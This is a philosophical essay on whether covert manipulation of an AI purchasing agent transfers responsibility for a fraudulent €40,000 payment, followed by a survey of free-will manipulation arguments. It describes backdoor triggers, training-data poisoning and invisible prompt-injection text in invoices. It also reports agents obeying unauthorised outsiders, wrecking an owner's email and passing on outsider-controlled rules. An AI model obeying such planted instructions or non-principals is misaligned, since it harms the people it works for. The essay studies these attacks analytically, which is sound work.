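# Does covert manipulation of an AI agent transfer responsibility for its actions?

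## What would it mean for responsibility to transfer when an AI agent is manipulated?

Covert manipulation of an AI agent means changing what the agent values, believes or does by a method hidden from the agent and the people who run it. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can pay bills, send emails or delete files as well as write text. When a manipulated agent does harm, someone has to decide who is to blame and who should put things right. Philosophers have worked for decades on whether people are responsible for acting on values that someone else secretly gave them. Their examples were mostly fictional, often involving neuroscientists who brainwash people, but methods for covertly manipulating AI agents exist.

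A natural answer is that responsibility transfers, meaning that the agent loses it and the manipulator, whether a person or a group, takes it on. A single case shows that this answer combines several claims.

A manufacturing firm uses an AI agent to compare suppliers, read invoices and make payments. A developer trained the agent's model. A software company, the deployer, built the model into a purchasing service and runs that service. A manager at the firm, the user, gives the agent its tasks. The agent pays €40,000 to a fraudster. The case has three versions, which differ in what happened before the payment.

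- Version A. The model contains a hidden response to a particular phrase, which the fraudster put there months ago. The phrase appears in an invoice, and the agent pays.
- Version B. The fraudster planted documents in the material on which the developer trained the model. They left the model with a lasting tendency to favour a certain supplier, which the fraudster owns. The agent picks that supplier over better ones and pays for goods that never arrive.
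- Version C. The model is exactly as its developer made it. An invoice that seems to come from a regular supplier carries text that a person looking at the page would not see. The text states new bank details and orders payment, and the agent obeys.

Version C has close counterparts in recent crime. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that the security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails showed human readers an ordinary false invoice for around $88,000 and carried invisible instructions for any AI agent that read the inbox. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, another security company, found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

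### What the fraudster changes

In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a vast quantity of text. Fine-tuning then adapts it to particular tasks or standards of behaviour, using a smaller body of chosen material. These definitions follow Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In their definition, an agent directs its own actions, but towards a goal that someone else has set.

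Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model trained on it acquires behaviour the planter wants. Such material can go unnoticed because developers gather much of their text from the public internet, and no team of people could read it all. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text. Fine-tuning data can also be poisoned, since it may come from a large number of human contributors.

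A backdoor is a hidden disposition that a model acts on only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Otherwise the model behaves normally, and because the trigger seldom appears in everyday work, that work gives nobody a reason to suspect a backdoor.

Poisoning is a way to compromise a model, and a backdoor is one possible result. Poisoned data can install a backdoor, or it can leave a general tendency with no trigger, as in version B. A backdoor can also get into a model without poisoned data. Someone who controls the model can build the backdoor in and then offer the model to others, a method that Vassilev and colleagues list separately as model poisoning. They cite research in which backdoors of this kind survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training, so a deployer who adapts a bought-in model cannot count on removing them. How the model was compromised matters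 for responsibility because it shows whose precautions failed, and the result matters because it shows what the agent was like when it paid.

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, without changing the agent's training. The agent then follows them as if they came from someone entitled to give them. This is possible because the deployer's standing instructions, the manager's request and the contents of the invoice all reach the language model through the same channel, with no reliable mark of which is an order and which is only something to read. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, consider this a structural feature of such systems that better engineering around the model will not remove. In their study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents with email accounts and file access misbehave.

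Two small experiments show the difference between the versions. The first replaces only the model with a clean copy, and the second cleans only the invoice.

| Version | What the fraudster changes | Clean model, same invoice | Same model, clean invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, backdoor | A dormant disposition | No payment | No payment, but the disposition remains |
| B, planted documents | The model's general character, in one respect | The agent picks a better supplier | The agent still pays; the invoice was never the problem |
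| C, hidden text | Only the information in front of the agent | The agent still pays | No payment, and nothing remains |

A changed agent can be hard to distinguish from an agent with changed information. Many agents keep notes from one task to the next. In one case that Shapira and colleagues report, an outsider got an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a document of rules that the outsider could keep editing. The agent later shared the link with a second agent without being asked. Nobody had retrained either model, yet the influence carried over from session to session much as an altered disposition would. The agent in version C has no such memory, so deleting the invoice would return it to its earlier state.

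### Two senses of "manipulation"

The word "manipulation" means one thing in everyday ethics and another in the debate about free will, and the three versions do not all fit the same meaning.

In everyday ethics, manipulation means pressure and trickery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates this with Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she is planning another. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, nag her, make her feel guilty or make her doubt her own judgement. These tactics all leave Tonya's values more or less unchanged.

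Philosophers who write about free will usually mean a far more drastic kind of manipulation, in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states by brain engineering, brainwashing or supernatural means. The encyclopedia entry calls this global manipulation. Cyr, in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, gives a version of the best-known example. Beth is a student with hobbies and friends. Her professor wants her to do nothing but study, fails to persuade her, and has neuroscientists secretly alter what she cares about. Beth then weighs a planned camping trip against an extra weekend of work and chooses the work. Nobody has lied to her about either option, and she reasons as carefully as ever, but she is reasoning from values that other people gave her.

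Version B is the closest of the three to Beth's case, although a bias toward one supplier is a much smaller change than a new set of priorities. Version C is closer to Irving's, since it gives false information to an unaltered agent. Version A falls somewhere between the two. A backdoor is somewhat like a hypnotist's command that takes effect only on a cue, and it need not affect the agent's behavior the rest of the time.

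The widespread judgement that manipulation takes away a person's freedom is about global manipulation. Few philosophers have explored whether Tonya is also less free, or less responsible, when she gives in to one of Irving's tactics, according to the same entry. Someone who argues that the agent in version C is not responsible because manipulated agents are not responsible is therefore using "manipulated" in two different senses.

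Not all manipulation is covert. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which fits deception and misdirection well but fits guilt trips and nagging poorly, because the victim will almost certainly notice them. The purchasing agent's case is covert in every version, but in version C different things are hidden from the manager and the agent. The manager cannot see the text. The agent reads all of it but does not know where it came from, so it treats a fraudster's order as legitimate. This fits the political theorist Alan Ware's older account of covert influence, in which the target does not know or understand how the influence works.

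### Four meanings of "responsible"

In another case in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent wrecked its owner's email set-up at the request of someone who had no authority over it. Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be at fault: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the programmers whose framework gave the agent unrestricted access to the machine, and the company whose training produced a model that could be persuaded this way. They don't choose among them, but note that the answer depends on whether we are asking how people actually assign blame, how they should, or how courts determine fault.

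It depends as well on what "responsible" means, because the word covers at least four relations between a party and a harm.

Being causally responsible for a harm means only having brought it about. A young child can be causally responsible for a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and unexpectedly sets off an explosion they had no reason to foresee. The person clearly helped cause the explosion but may not be to blame for it. The purchasing agent caused the €40,000 loss in all three versions. So did the fraudster and, in a weak sense, the manager who gave the agent its task.

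An agent is morally responsible for an act or its outcome when it is fitting to blame or praise the agent for it. The person at the switch may lack this kind of responsibility, and the philosophical argument about manipulation is about the same kind.

Answering for a harm is owing something because of it: an explanation, an apology, repair or a penalty. A party can owe some of these without deserving blame. Suppose the software company did everything that anyone could reasonably ask of it. It still owes the firm an account of what its agent did with the firm's money, and perhaps a refund. (Some philosophers, David Shoemaker among them, use the related word "answerability" for something narrower, a person's responsibility for their evaluative judgements.)

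Legal liability is what the law makes a party pay or undergo, and it has its own rules. As a post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains, the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. A bank and its customer could therefore argue over the €40,000 without discussing who behaved badly.

Writers on AI agents do not always say which relation they mean by "responsibility." *Agents of Chaos* explicitly uses the word to mean the accountability of people and institutions, and makes no claim about whether the agents are moral agents. A sentence in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to the people behind them, is easier to misread. It says that when injected or poisoned input makes an agent deviate from its task, the operator's account remains responsible for the session, while the outside attacker is the proximate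 cause, roughly the cause directly behind the harm. This links the account to the session and the attacker to the harm, but leaves open whether the operator was innocent or grossly careless.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible if and only if they meet two conditions. The control condition requires that the person acted with enough freedom. The knowledge condition requires that they were aware, in the relevant way, of what they were doing.

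The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. At a gym, John presses a button on the wall that starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John pressed the button freely, so he had control. But if he thought it was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing in the relevant sense, and he seems not to be to blame. The entry lists four things he might need to be aware of: what the action is, what makes it wrong, what it may lead to, and that he could do something else. Philosophers dispute each of these.

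Lists of the conditions for responsibility vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) adds a causal connection between the person and the outcome as a separate condition. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, other philosophers treat knowledge as part of control. These differences matter little for the purchasing agent, because on any of these lists a party can escape blame by lacking control or knowledge.

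Ignorance does not always excuse, though. Suppose a sign above the button reads "Caution: activates treadmill" and John never bothered to look. Most philosophers would then say that his ignorance was his own fault and that he is to blame for the fall. Some describe this as a "transfer" of blame from his earlier failure to look to his later press of the button. Both the failure and the press are John's, so this kind of transfer gives no support to the idea that blame can pass from one party to another, which a transfer from agent to manipulator would require.

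The two conditions sort the parties to the €40,000 payment fairly quickly, with one large exception. The fraudster acted freely and knew the purpose. Version B raises a small difficulty, since someone who plants documents in training data may not know which firm will pay, or how much. Some philosophers require a belief about the specific harm that occurred, while others require only a belief that somebody would suffer some kind of harm. The second view seems better here, because a person who poisons a well is responsible for the harm even without knowing who will drink from it. The developer, the deployer and the manager did not know about the fraud, so their responsibility depends on whether they are like the John who could not have known or the John who ignored the sign.

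The exception is the agent, because philosophers disagree about whether an AI model can meet either condition. Shapira and colleagues judged that the agents they tested in early 2026 could carry out sub-tasks on their own but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to refer back to their owner. A human clerk with that limitation would have at least a partial excuse for paying a doubtful invoice, whether or not a fraudster was involved, but the limitation would also be a reason not to have put the clerk in charge of payments.

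### Three claims inside "transfer"

Someone who says that responsibility transfers from the agent to the manipulator may be making any of three claims:

- Excuse: the manipulation excuses the AI agent.
- Gain: the manipulator gains the responsibility that the agent loses.
- Relief: the manipulation relieves the developer, the deployer and the user of responsibility.

Each of these three claims can be true when the other two are false. They are easy to mistake for a single claim because all three seem to hold in a simple story of a clever criminal and a helpless victim.

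If the agent in version C is excused because it had no way to tell that the hidden text was forged, this does not make the fraudster more to blame, unless blame comes in a fixed amount that the parties must divide. The fraudster was already fully to blame for planning and carrying out the theft. The agent's excuse also doesn't relieve the software company of any responsibility, since the company knew about attacks of this kind and still let the agent accept new bank details without a phone call to the supplier.

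Gain is harder to isolate because, as worded, it presupposes that the agent loses some responsibility, though not necessarily all of it. An example with a human clerk in the agent's place avoids doubts about whether machines can be responsible. A fraudster has spent months secretly manipulating the clerk's loyalties, and she suspects that the new account is false but pays anyway. Anyone who believes that blame can pass between people could say that some of hers has passed to him. She is still partly to blame, so the manipulation has not excused her. The finance director who had abolished the second signature on large payments is also still to blame.

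As for relief, the developer, the deployer and the manager are not to blame if they took every reasonable precaution and had no way of knowing about the fraud. This is true even if the clerk knows the invoice is forged and pays it out of spite towards her employer. She then has no excuse, so she keeps all her responsibility and none transfers to the fraudster. The others escape blame because of their own care and blameless ignorance. They would need both even if the clerk had been fully deceived, because a manipulator's involvement does not by itself show that anyone else was careful.

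Excuse and relief can also occur together without gain, and this combination worries people who write about a "responsibility gap". Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for harms that a learning machine causes and for which no one is responsible, because no one had enough control over the machine. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that commit crimes. The law cannot hold the agent responsible because the agent lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity. Neither the developer nor the user could predict what the agent would do. The paper lists prompt injection by a third party among the ways an agent may depart from what its user asked, and concludes that an agent may commit a crime for which no one is responsible.

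That conclusion is premature for prompt injection. Misalignment and plain error may have no culprit, but someone writes an injected instruction. Whoever wrote the hidden text in version C had both control and knowledge, so the list of agent, developer and user omits the one party who plainly meets both conditions.

The conclusion also treats the developer's and the user's failure to predict the outcome as enough to clear them, but they might have foreseen the type of attack without foreseeing this instance. Blame was also hard to assign in the older case of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a confusing interface and overconfidence in the software, and the investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any single person. Philosophers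 call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing stresses that this difficulty does not mean nobody was responsible, since many of those involved could have acted differently.

If nobody can identify the fraudster, he is no less to blame, but he will not explain himself or return the €40,000. Only a party who can be found could then answer for the loss, and that party may have done nothing wrong.

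## Why would manipulation remove an agent's responsibility?

The idea that manipulation excuses an AI agent draws on stories about people that philosophers wrote to test a claim about free will. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists think people can be morally responsible even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists think they cannot. Incompatibilists turned to manipulation because readers may well excuse a murderer when told that a team of neuroscientists fixed his decision, even if they would not excuse him when told that the distant past fixed it.

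### The four cases

Derk Pereboom, an incompatibilist, published the standard form of his four-case argument in 2001 and revised it in 2014. In every case, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and the reasoning in his brain is exactly the same except for its causes. The cases below are in the 2014 wording, which *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism* (Latham and Tierney, 2022) quotes in full.

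- Case 1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain with a radio-like device. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish. They know that he will then decide to kill White, which he would not have done otherwise.
- Case 2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. They intended that in his present circumstances he would decide to kill White.
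- Case 3. There are no neuroscientists. The training practices of Plum's community gave him the same selfish way of reasoning before he was able to prevent or change it.
- Case 4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe, and the past and the laws of nature lead him to the same decision.

The argument would prove little if Plum were insane or a puppet, so Pereboom gives him the capacities that leading compatibilists have asked for. Buckareff (2025) lists four such conditions in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. David Hume and A. J. Ayer required an act to flow from the agent's character without constraint. Plum is often selfish, and no irresistible desire drives him. Harry Frankfurt required that people want to be moved by the desires they act on, and Plum does. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza required reasons-responsiveness,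 the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. Plum would have spared White in some situations where his reasons were different. R. Jay Wallace required the ability to grasp moral reasons and control one's behaviour by them, and Plum does this when the selfish reasons are weaker.

Pereboom expects readers to judge that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. Case 2 puts a delay between the neuroscientists' work and the murder. Case 3 replaces their technology with special training during Plum's upbringing. Case 4 removes that training and leaves only ordinary causes. If none of these changes affects his responsibility, a reader who excuses Plum in Case 1 must also excuse him in Case 4, along with everyone else in a deterministic universe.

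Other people shape Plum in Cases 1 to 3, but nobody does in Case 4, which invites an objection to the step from Case 3 to Case 4. William Lycan had suggested that such stories bother us because the victim is another person's puppet. Pereboom replies with an extra case in which a machine that formed by chance, without a designer, produces the same states in Plum. He thinks Plum would still not be responsible. A compatibilist could add a rule that manipulation by machines also excuses, but Pereboom sees no reason for this rule except that it gives compatibilists the answer they want. He concludes that the best explanation for why Plum is not responsible is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

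Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, considers this last inference unnecessary and the machine crucial. Without the machine, readers might excuse Plum only because other people used him, and that reason would not apply in Case 4.

### The zygote argument

Alfred Mele tells a story in which the manipulator finishes her work before the victim is born. Diana, a goddess, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of her deterministic universe and its laws, so she can work out which fertilised egg, or zygote, will grow into a man whose action brings the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman named Mary. The child, Ernie, becomes a self-controlled adult who reasons well, and at about thirty he does what Diana planned. De Marco and Cyr write in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that many readers will think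 Ernie is not responsible for it. Mele is undecided about whether he is.

Diana did not tamper with Ernie's mind, because he had no mind when she acted. Every other zygote in that universe also develops as the past and the laws of nature determine, so it is hard to say what sets Ernie apart. Fischer doubts that Ernie should be excused at all. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he supposes that two ordinary parents conceive Ernie with equally specific intentions about what their son will do. Their intentions seem irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible, and if so, it is unclear why a goddess's intentions should matter more.

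The stories about Plum and Ernie share a form, which De Marco and Cyr set out roughly like this:

1. The manipulated agent is not responsible for the act.
2. No difference that matters to responsibility separates the manipulated agent from an ordinary agent in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore, an ordinary agent in a deterministic universe is not responsible either.

Even if both premises are true, they do not show that determinism is what removes responsibility. In *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, Mickelson (2020) argues that the premises, as Mele originally worded them, establish only that there are no free agents if determinism is true, possibly for a reason unrelated to determinism. Pereboom's appeal to the best explanation is therefore useful after all. Compatibilism can be false without it, but the claim that determinism removes responsibility needs support of that kind.

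The first premise may also be stronger than incompatibilists need. In *A new approach to manipulation arguments*, Patrick Todd argues that they need only show that manipulation makes Ernie less blameworthy, since compatibilists would then have to explain why determinism does not make everyone less blameworthy. Capes and Tierney have each replied that a compatibilist can accept that determinism makes everyone less blameworthy, because people would still be blameworthy to some degree.

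### The hard-line reply

A hard-line reply rejects the first premise and maintains that Plum can be responsible even in Case 1. Michael McKenna defends this reply by running Pereboom's argument backwards. He begins with Case 4, where someone with an open mind about free will has no decisive reason to say that Plum is not responsible, and so should leave the question open. Since Pereboom holds that there is no relevant difference between neighbouring cases, the question should also stay open in Case 3, then Case 2, and finally Case 1. This does not prove that Plum is to blame, but it undermines Pereboom's argument, which needs a firm verdict of "not responsible" in Case 1.

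McKenna still has to explain why Case 1 feels so different from Case 4. He suggests that our intuitions developed alongside our ordinary practices and don't settle very strange cases. Other philosophers suspect that, because we rightly blame the neuroscientists for White's death, we wrongly infer that Plum is not to blame. We could make the same mistake about an AI agent, thinking it innocent merely because the fraudster is so obviously guilty. We can check for this mistake by imagining a manipulator who isn't guilty. Mele imagines a Diana who is "stark raving mad" and so not responsible herself. If Ernie still seems blameless, the reason can't be that Diana is guilty.

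Hard-liners disagree about how much manipulation affects responsibility. Frankfurt holds that the origin of an agent's attitudes affects neither whether the agent is responsible nor how responsible they are. McKenna has held that people manipulated in mid-life are as responsible for their later acts as anyone with the same make-up, but are responsible for fewer things, because they did not form the character from which they now act. Cyr thinks compatibilists must accept that, in some such cases, the person is less responsible for the act itself.

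Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, objects to giving ordinary cases priority. He thinks most people start out assuming that wrongdoers deserve blame and do not face up to what determinism would imply. He tells manipulation stories to make those implications vivid, so starting from Case 4 would bring back the assumption he wants to test. Yet he concedes that the argument is "not rationally coercive", meaning that a compatibilist can consider Plum and still find him responsible without being irrational.

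Some hard-liners ask readers to consider the murder from Plum's point of view, from which he has reasons to weigh and a choice to make. Moore attributes this approach to McKenna and Sofia Jeppsson and argues that it fails. The approach has an evident weakness when the manipulation is covert, because the manipulated agent can't detect the manipulation from their own point of view.

### Soft-line replies

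Soft-liners agree that Plum is not responsible but reject the second premise, so they have to name a condition for responsibility that ordinary people meet and he does not. Their recurring problem is that an incompatibilist can rewrite the story so that Plum meets the new condition too, and Case 1 has already been revised this way once.

In the 2001 version, the neuroscientists had created Plum and were "directly producing his every state from moment to moment". Pereboom also wrote that Plum typically regulated his own behaviour by moral reasons. Demetriou (the same philosopher as Mickelson) asks in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* (2010) whether Plum or the neuroscientists control his behaviour. If Plum does, the neuroscientists' influence is too small to excuse him. If they do, he lacks the self-regulation that compatibilists have always required, so compatibilists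 can excuse him without giving up any of their view.

The single press of a button in the 2014 version avoids this dilemma. Pereboom compares its effect to everyday disturbances. People tend to behave badly after disappointing news, and a bad smell can make them judge others more harshly, but nobody says they have stopped being agents. Matheson thinks the revision weakened the argument and was unnecessary.

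In *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, Fischer looks for a difference between Case 1 and Case 2. On the theory he developed with Ravizza, an agent is responsible for an act only if the reasoning behind it is responsive to reasons and is the agent's own, which depends partly on the agent's history. In Case 1, the neuroscientists have replaced Plum's way of reasoning with another. In Case 2, they only gave him his initial dispositions. Everyone starts with dispositions they didn't choose, and Plum has since made his reasoning his own. Fischer offers this distinction tentatively, and he is not even sure that Plum lacks responsibility in Case 1, because a "strongly" selfish process of reasoning need not be irresistible.

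Pereboom answers the point about irresistibility by imagining that selfishness comes in units. Suppose it takes at least 15 units to guarantee that Plum decides to kill White, and the neuroscientists induce exactly 15 because extra units are expensive. If Plum had just received an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16 units, and he would have spared White. His selfishness was therefore resistible, and his reasoning did respond to circumstances.

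Eddy Nahmias raised the further worry that readers may picture the neuroscientists standing by to increase the dose if Plum wavers. Plum would then be in a different situation from an ordinary selfish man, whom a little more kindness might have stopped. Pereboom removes the difference by stipulating that the equipment cannot produce more than 15 units.

His argument about ownership is similar. If one brief outside influence means that Plum's reasoning is no longer his own, then someone who behaves generously after good news is not acting from her own reasoning either, a conclusion Fischer would not want to accept.

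This is a good answer to Fischer, but it creates a problem for Pereboom. The more the button resembles a pay rise or a lost football match, the easier it is to blame Plum, just as we blame a supporter who is rude after a defeat. For readers who waver, Pereboom stresses again that the neuroscientists calculated and delivered the dose that would guarantee the murder. That makes the argument depend on somebody's plan again, although the machine without a designer was meant to show that plans are irrelevant.

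### Does Plum decide anything?

In a soft-line reply based on the neuroscientists' plan, Buckareff argues that Plum does not exercise intentional agency at all in Case 1, so the question of whether Plum acts freely does not arise.

The argument starts from an example of Donald Davidson's, in which a climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of another man on his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold. He gets what he wanted because he wanted it, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this causal deviance because the right mental state causes the right movement in the wrong way.

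Sometimes the route from a person's intention to their movement passes through someone else's intentions. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who can read a person's intentions from their brain and who decides, on one occasion, to produce the nerve impulses needed to carry one out. The person's body moves as they intended, but the neurophysiologist decides whether it moves.

Buckareff finds the same structure in Case 1. Plum begins a process of his own when he sets out to make up his mind about White. For the result to count as his decision, he must also guide the process to its end, but the neuroscientists guide it to the end they have chosen, so the agency involved in the decision is theirs. Buckareff would say the same if the button had only made the murder more likely, so his argument doesn't depend on determinism. In Case 4, no one else intervenes, so Plum guides his own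 deliberation and decides.

If someone programs a brain implant to carry out their plan, the implant defeats the victim's agency just as that person's direct intervention would. An implant that replaces damaged brain tissue and helps a person reach their own decisions does not defeat their agency. A backdoor in an AI model looks more like the first implant, but this comparison assumes that the model has agency of its own.

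The neuroscientists probably do not guide Plum's reasoning in the way Buckareff needs. In the 2014 wording, they press the button before he begins to reason, and his own deliberation then leads him to the murder. Buckareff describes them as directing the deliberation itself, which better fits the 2001 wording, where they control Plum moment by moment. The machine without a designer is also a problem for his account. It has no plan and carries out nobody else's, so his account seems to imply that Plum would make a genuine decision under its influence, even though exactly the same thing would be happening in his brain as when the neuroscientists intervene. Buckareff limits his claim to Case 1. He is unsure whether a soft line is best for Cases 2 and 3 or for Ernie, and also finds McKenna's hard line attractive.

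### Manipulating one person or everyone

Latham and Tierney look for the difference in Plum's circumstances instead of his mind. They start from P. F. Strawson's view that to be responsible is to be an appropriate target of blame, praise and attitudes such as resentment. In Cases 1 to 3, manipulation affects only Plum, so we can excuse him and still blame and praise everyone else. In Case 4, determinism affects everyone, so excusing Plum would mean excusing everyone. The practice of holding people responsible would then collapse or change drastically, and so would the relationships that depend on it. Strawson thinks we are too deeply committed to those relationships to take that prospect seriously.

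Latham and Tierney argue that Pereboom faces a dilemma if he tries to make the cases match by changing how many people they cover. If someone manipulates every human being in Case 1, including the neuroscientists, then Case 1 is like Case 4, but it is no longer clear that Plum is excused, since excusing him would again mean excusing everyone. If Plum is instead the only determined person in Case 4, readers may well excuse him, but that would not show that anyone is excused in a universe where everyone is determined.

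This reply has trouble with cases in between. Latham and Tierney think the practice could not survive if manipulation excused 99.9 per cent of people, but they cannot say where the threshold lies. If manipulation affected half, they can imagine the practice developing either way. Pereboom also believes that close relationships could do without the idea that wrongdoers deserve blame. Latham and Tierney answer that he still expects our practices to change, and that this is enough to distinguish Case 4 from the others.

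The more serious weakness is Strawson's starting point. Many philosophers hold that we should blame people because they are responsible, and that blaming them does not make them responsible. For these philosophers, what we would lose by excusing everyone is not evidence that anyone is responsible. Latham and Tierney acknowledge that such philosophers cannot use the argument exactly as it stands.

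### What someone must accept to excuse an AI agent

Suppose someone says that the purchasing agent is not to blame for the €40,000 payment because a fraudster manipulated it. They need only the argument's first premise, that a manipulated agent is not responsible, but it must be true of this agent. Pereboom accepts this premise, and so do soft-liners, at least for Case 1, although they disagree with him about free will. Latham and Tierney grant it only for the sake of argument. Anyone who uses it must still answer the hard-liners, who reject it. If only Todd's weaker version is true, the agent has a partial excuse.

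The premise does not depend on determinism. De Marco and Cyr describe stories in which the victim has a small chance of losing consciousness just before deciding, and the past does not settle whether this happens. The victim stays awake and does what the manipulator wanted. The decision was not inevitable, yet the victim still seems not to be responsible.

Whether blame can transfer also depends on the reason for accepting the premise. Pereboom excuses Plum because factors beyond his control determined his decision. In a deterministic universe this is equally true of the fraudster, so nobody would deserve blame for the lost money and there would be none to transfer. To excuse the agent and still blame the fraudster, one needs a reason that applies to manipulated agents in particular, such as Fischer's point about ownership or Buckareff's about guidance. Stephen Kearns turns this into a dilemma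 for incompatibilists. If manipulation itself removes responsibility, ordinary people differ from its victims and the second premise is false. If it does not, the story should support incompatibilism just as well without a manipulator.

The premise is also about agents who would otherwise be responsible, such as Plum, who has a character, reflects on his desires and understands moral reasons. An AI model that lacks the capacities for responsibility is not to blame for the payment, but the manipulation is not the reason, because the model would not have been to blame without the fraudster either.

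Finally, the stories test whether the victim has enough control. De Marco and Cyr point out that the victim's knowledge is not usually in question, and Plum knows he is killing White. The agent in version C, by contrast, paid because hidden text gave it false bank details. If it has an excuse, the obvious one is ignorance. That would also excuse a careful clerk who paid a convincing forgery, whether or not Plum is responsible for the killing.

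## What must an agent's history be like for it to be responsible?

Many soft-liners think Plum's past sets him apart from ordinary people. Mele's 1995 story shows why the past might matter. Cyr's story of the professor who has a student's values altered is a version of it.

Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth prefers a broader life, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists, who conclude that Ann's unusual ranking of values explains her output. Brainwashers then give Beth the same ranking and remove every value that competes with it. Beth now works as hard as Ann and enjoys it as much. If the two women reflected critically on their priorities, they would reach the same conclusions.

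Hakli and Mäkelä quote Mele's story of Ann and Beth in full in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. Mele judges that Ann governs her own life and Beth does not. Since the women are psychological twins, the difference must lie in how each came to have her values.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, states the general claim more exactly: agents are sometimes responsible for an act partly because of how they came to be in the state of mind behind it. They could have reached the same state by another route and done the same thing without being responsible for it. Accounts that accept this claim are history-sensitive. Structural accounts reject it because they hold that only the agent's make-up at the time of acting matters. Collins and de Haan describe the history-sensitive view, which they call historicism, as a condition on any responsible entity,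 so it would cover a company as well as a person.

Beth's story is about self-government, and nobody would blame her for working too hard. Mele later told two stories about killers. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was young, he deliberately trained himself out of his reservations about torturing animals. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists replace her values with Chuck's while she sleeps. Her memory is intact, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits everything she now cares about, and kills him that afternoon. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, expect many readers to blame Chuck but not Sally.

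### Which changes of values excuse?

In his 1995 book, Mele argues that an attitude, such as a value or a preference, is not authentically a person's own if the person is compelled to have it and did not arrange the compulsion. An attitude is compelled only if it is practically unsheddable, meaning that the person cannot get rid of it or greatly weaken it by their own efforts. The brainwashers also bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and reject attitudes when they installed her new values.

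Whether someone can shed a value depends on how long they have. McKenna (2016) points out in *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility* that a value may be unsheddable during five minutes of deliberation but sheddable over the following five years.

Mele allows for compulsion without bypassing. He imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable attitudes. The devil bypasses nothing, because the agent had no capacities for control before it existed. Mele still calls these attitudes "compelled innate pro-attitudes". He extends the idea to existing agents who cannot yet control their mental lives when someone engineers their attitudes. Hakli and Mäkelä note that the source of the compulsion does not have to be an agent.

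A person can be responsible for acting on an attitude that someone else implanted. In Mele's example, Carl has promised himself not to snack for six months. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give him a resistible urge to snack about once a day, and he gives in about 5 per cent of the time. Carl also has ordinary urges of the same strength, and Mele finds it implausible that his responsibility depends on which kind he gave in to. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, uses Carl to show that bypassing alone does not remove responsibility. If it did, much everyday advertising might remove people's responsibility for how they respond to it.

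Mele therefore describes a much narrower excuse for acts. In his 2019 version, a person does not act freely and is not responsible for the act if all four of these conditions hold:

1. For years, until manipulators intervened, the person's values ruled out even a desire to do anything of this kind.
2. The person was responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Very recent manipulation suddenly and radically changed the values, which made the act attractive. The person did not consent to the manipulation and is not responsible for it.
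4. Because of the change, the person either cannot intentionally do otherwise, or can do so only because of other values that the manipulation also produced and that are radically unlike the old ones.

The inability in the fourth condition is the kind Martin Luther reportedly expressed when he said he could do no other. He was reasoning properly and saw only one acceptable course. Sally meets all four conditions if her kindness was partly her own achievement.

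Because the conditions describe an excuse, they require only that a responsible agent's past not contain this combination of events. Mele calls this a negative historical requirement. Someone whose values were mixed, or changed only a little, does not meet these conditions but might have another excuse. De Marco reports that Mele thinks a person who meets the other three conditions but not the second would still be excused.

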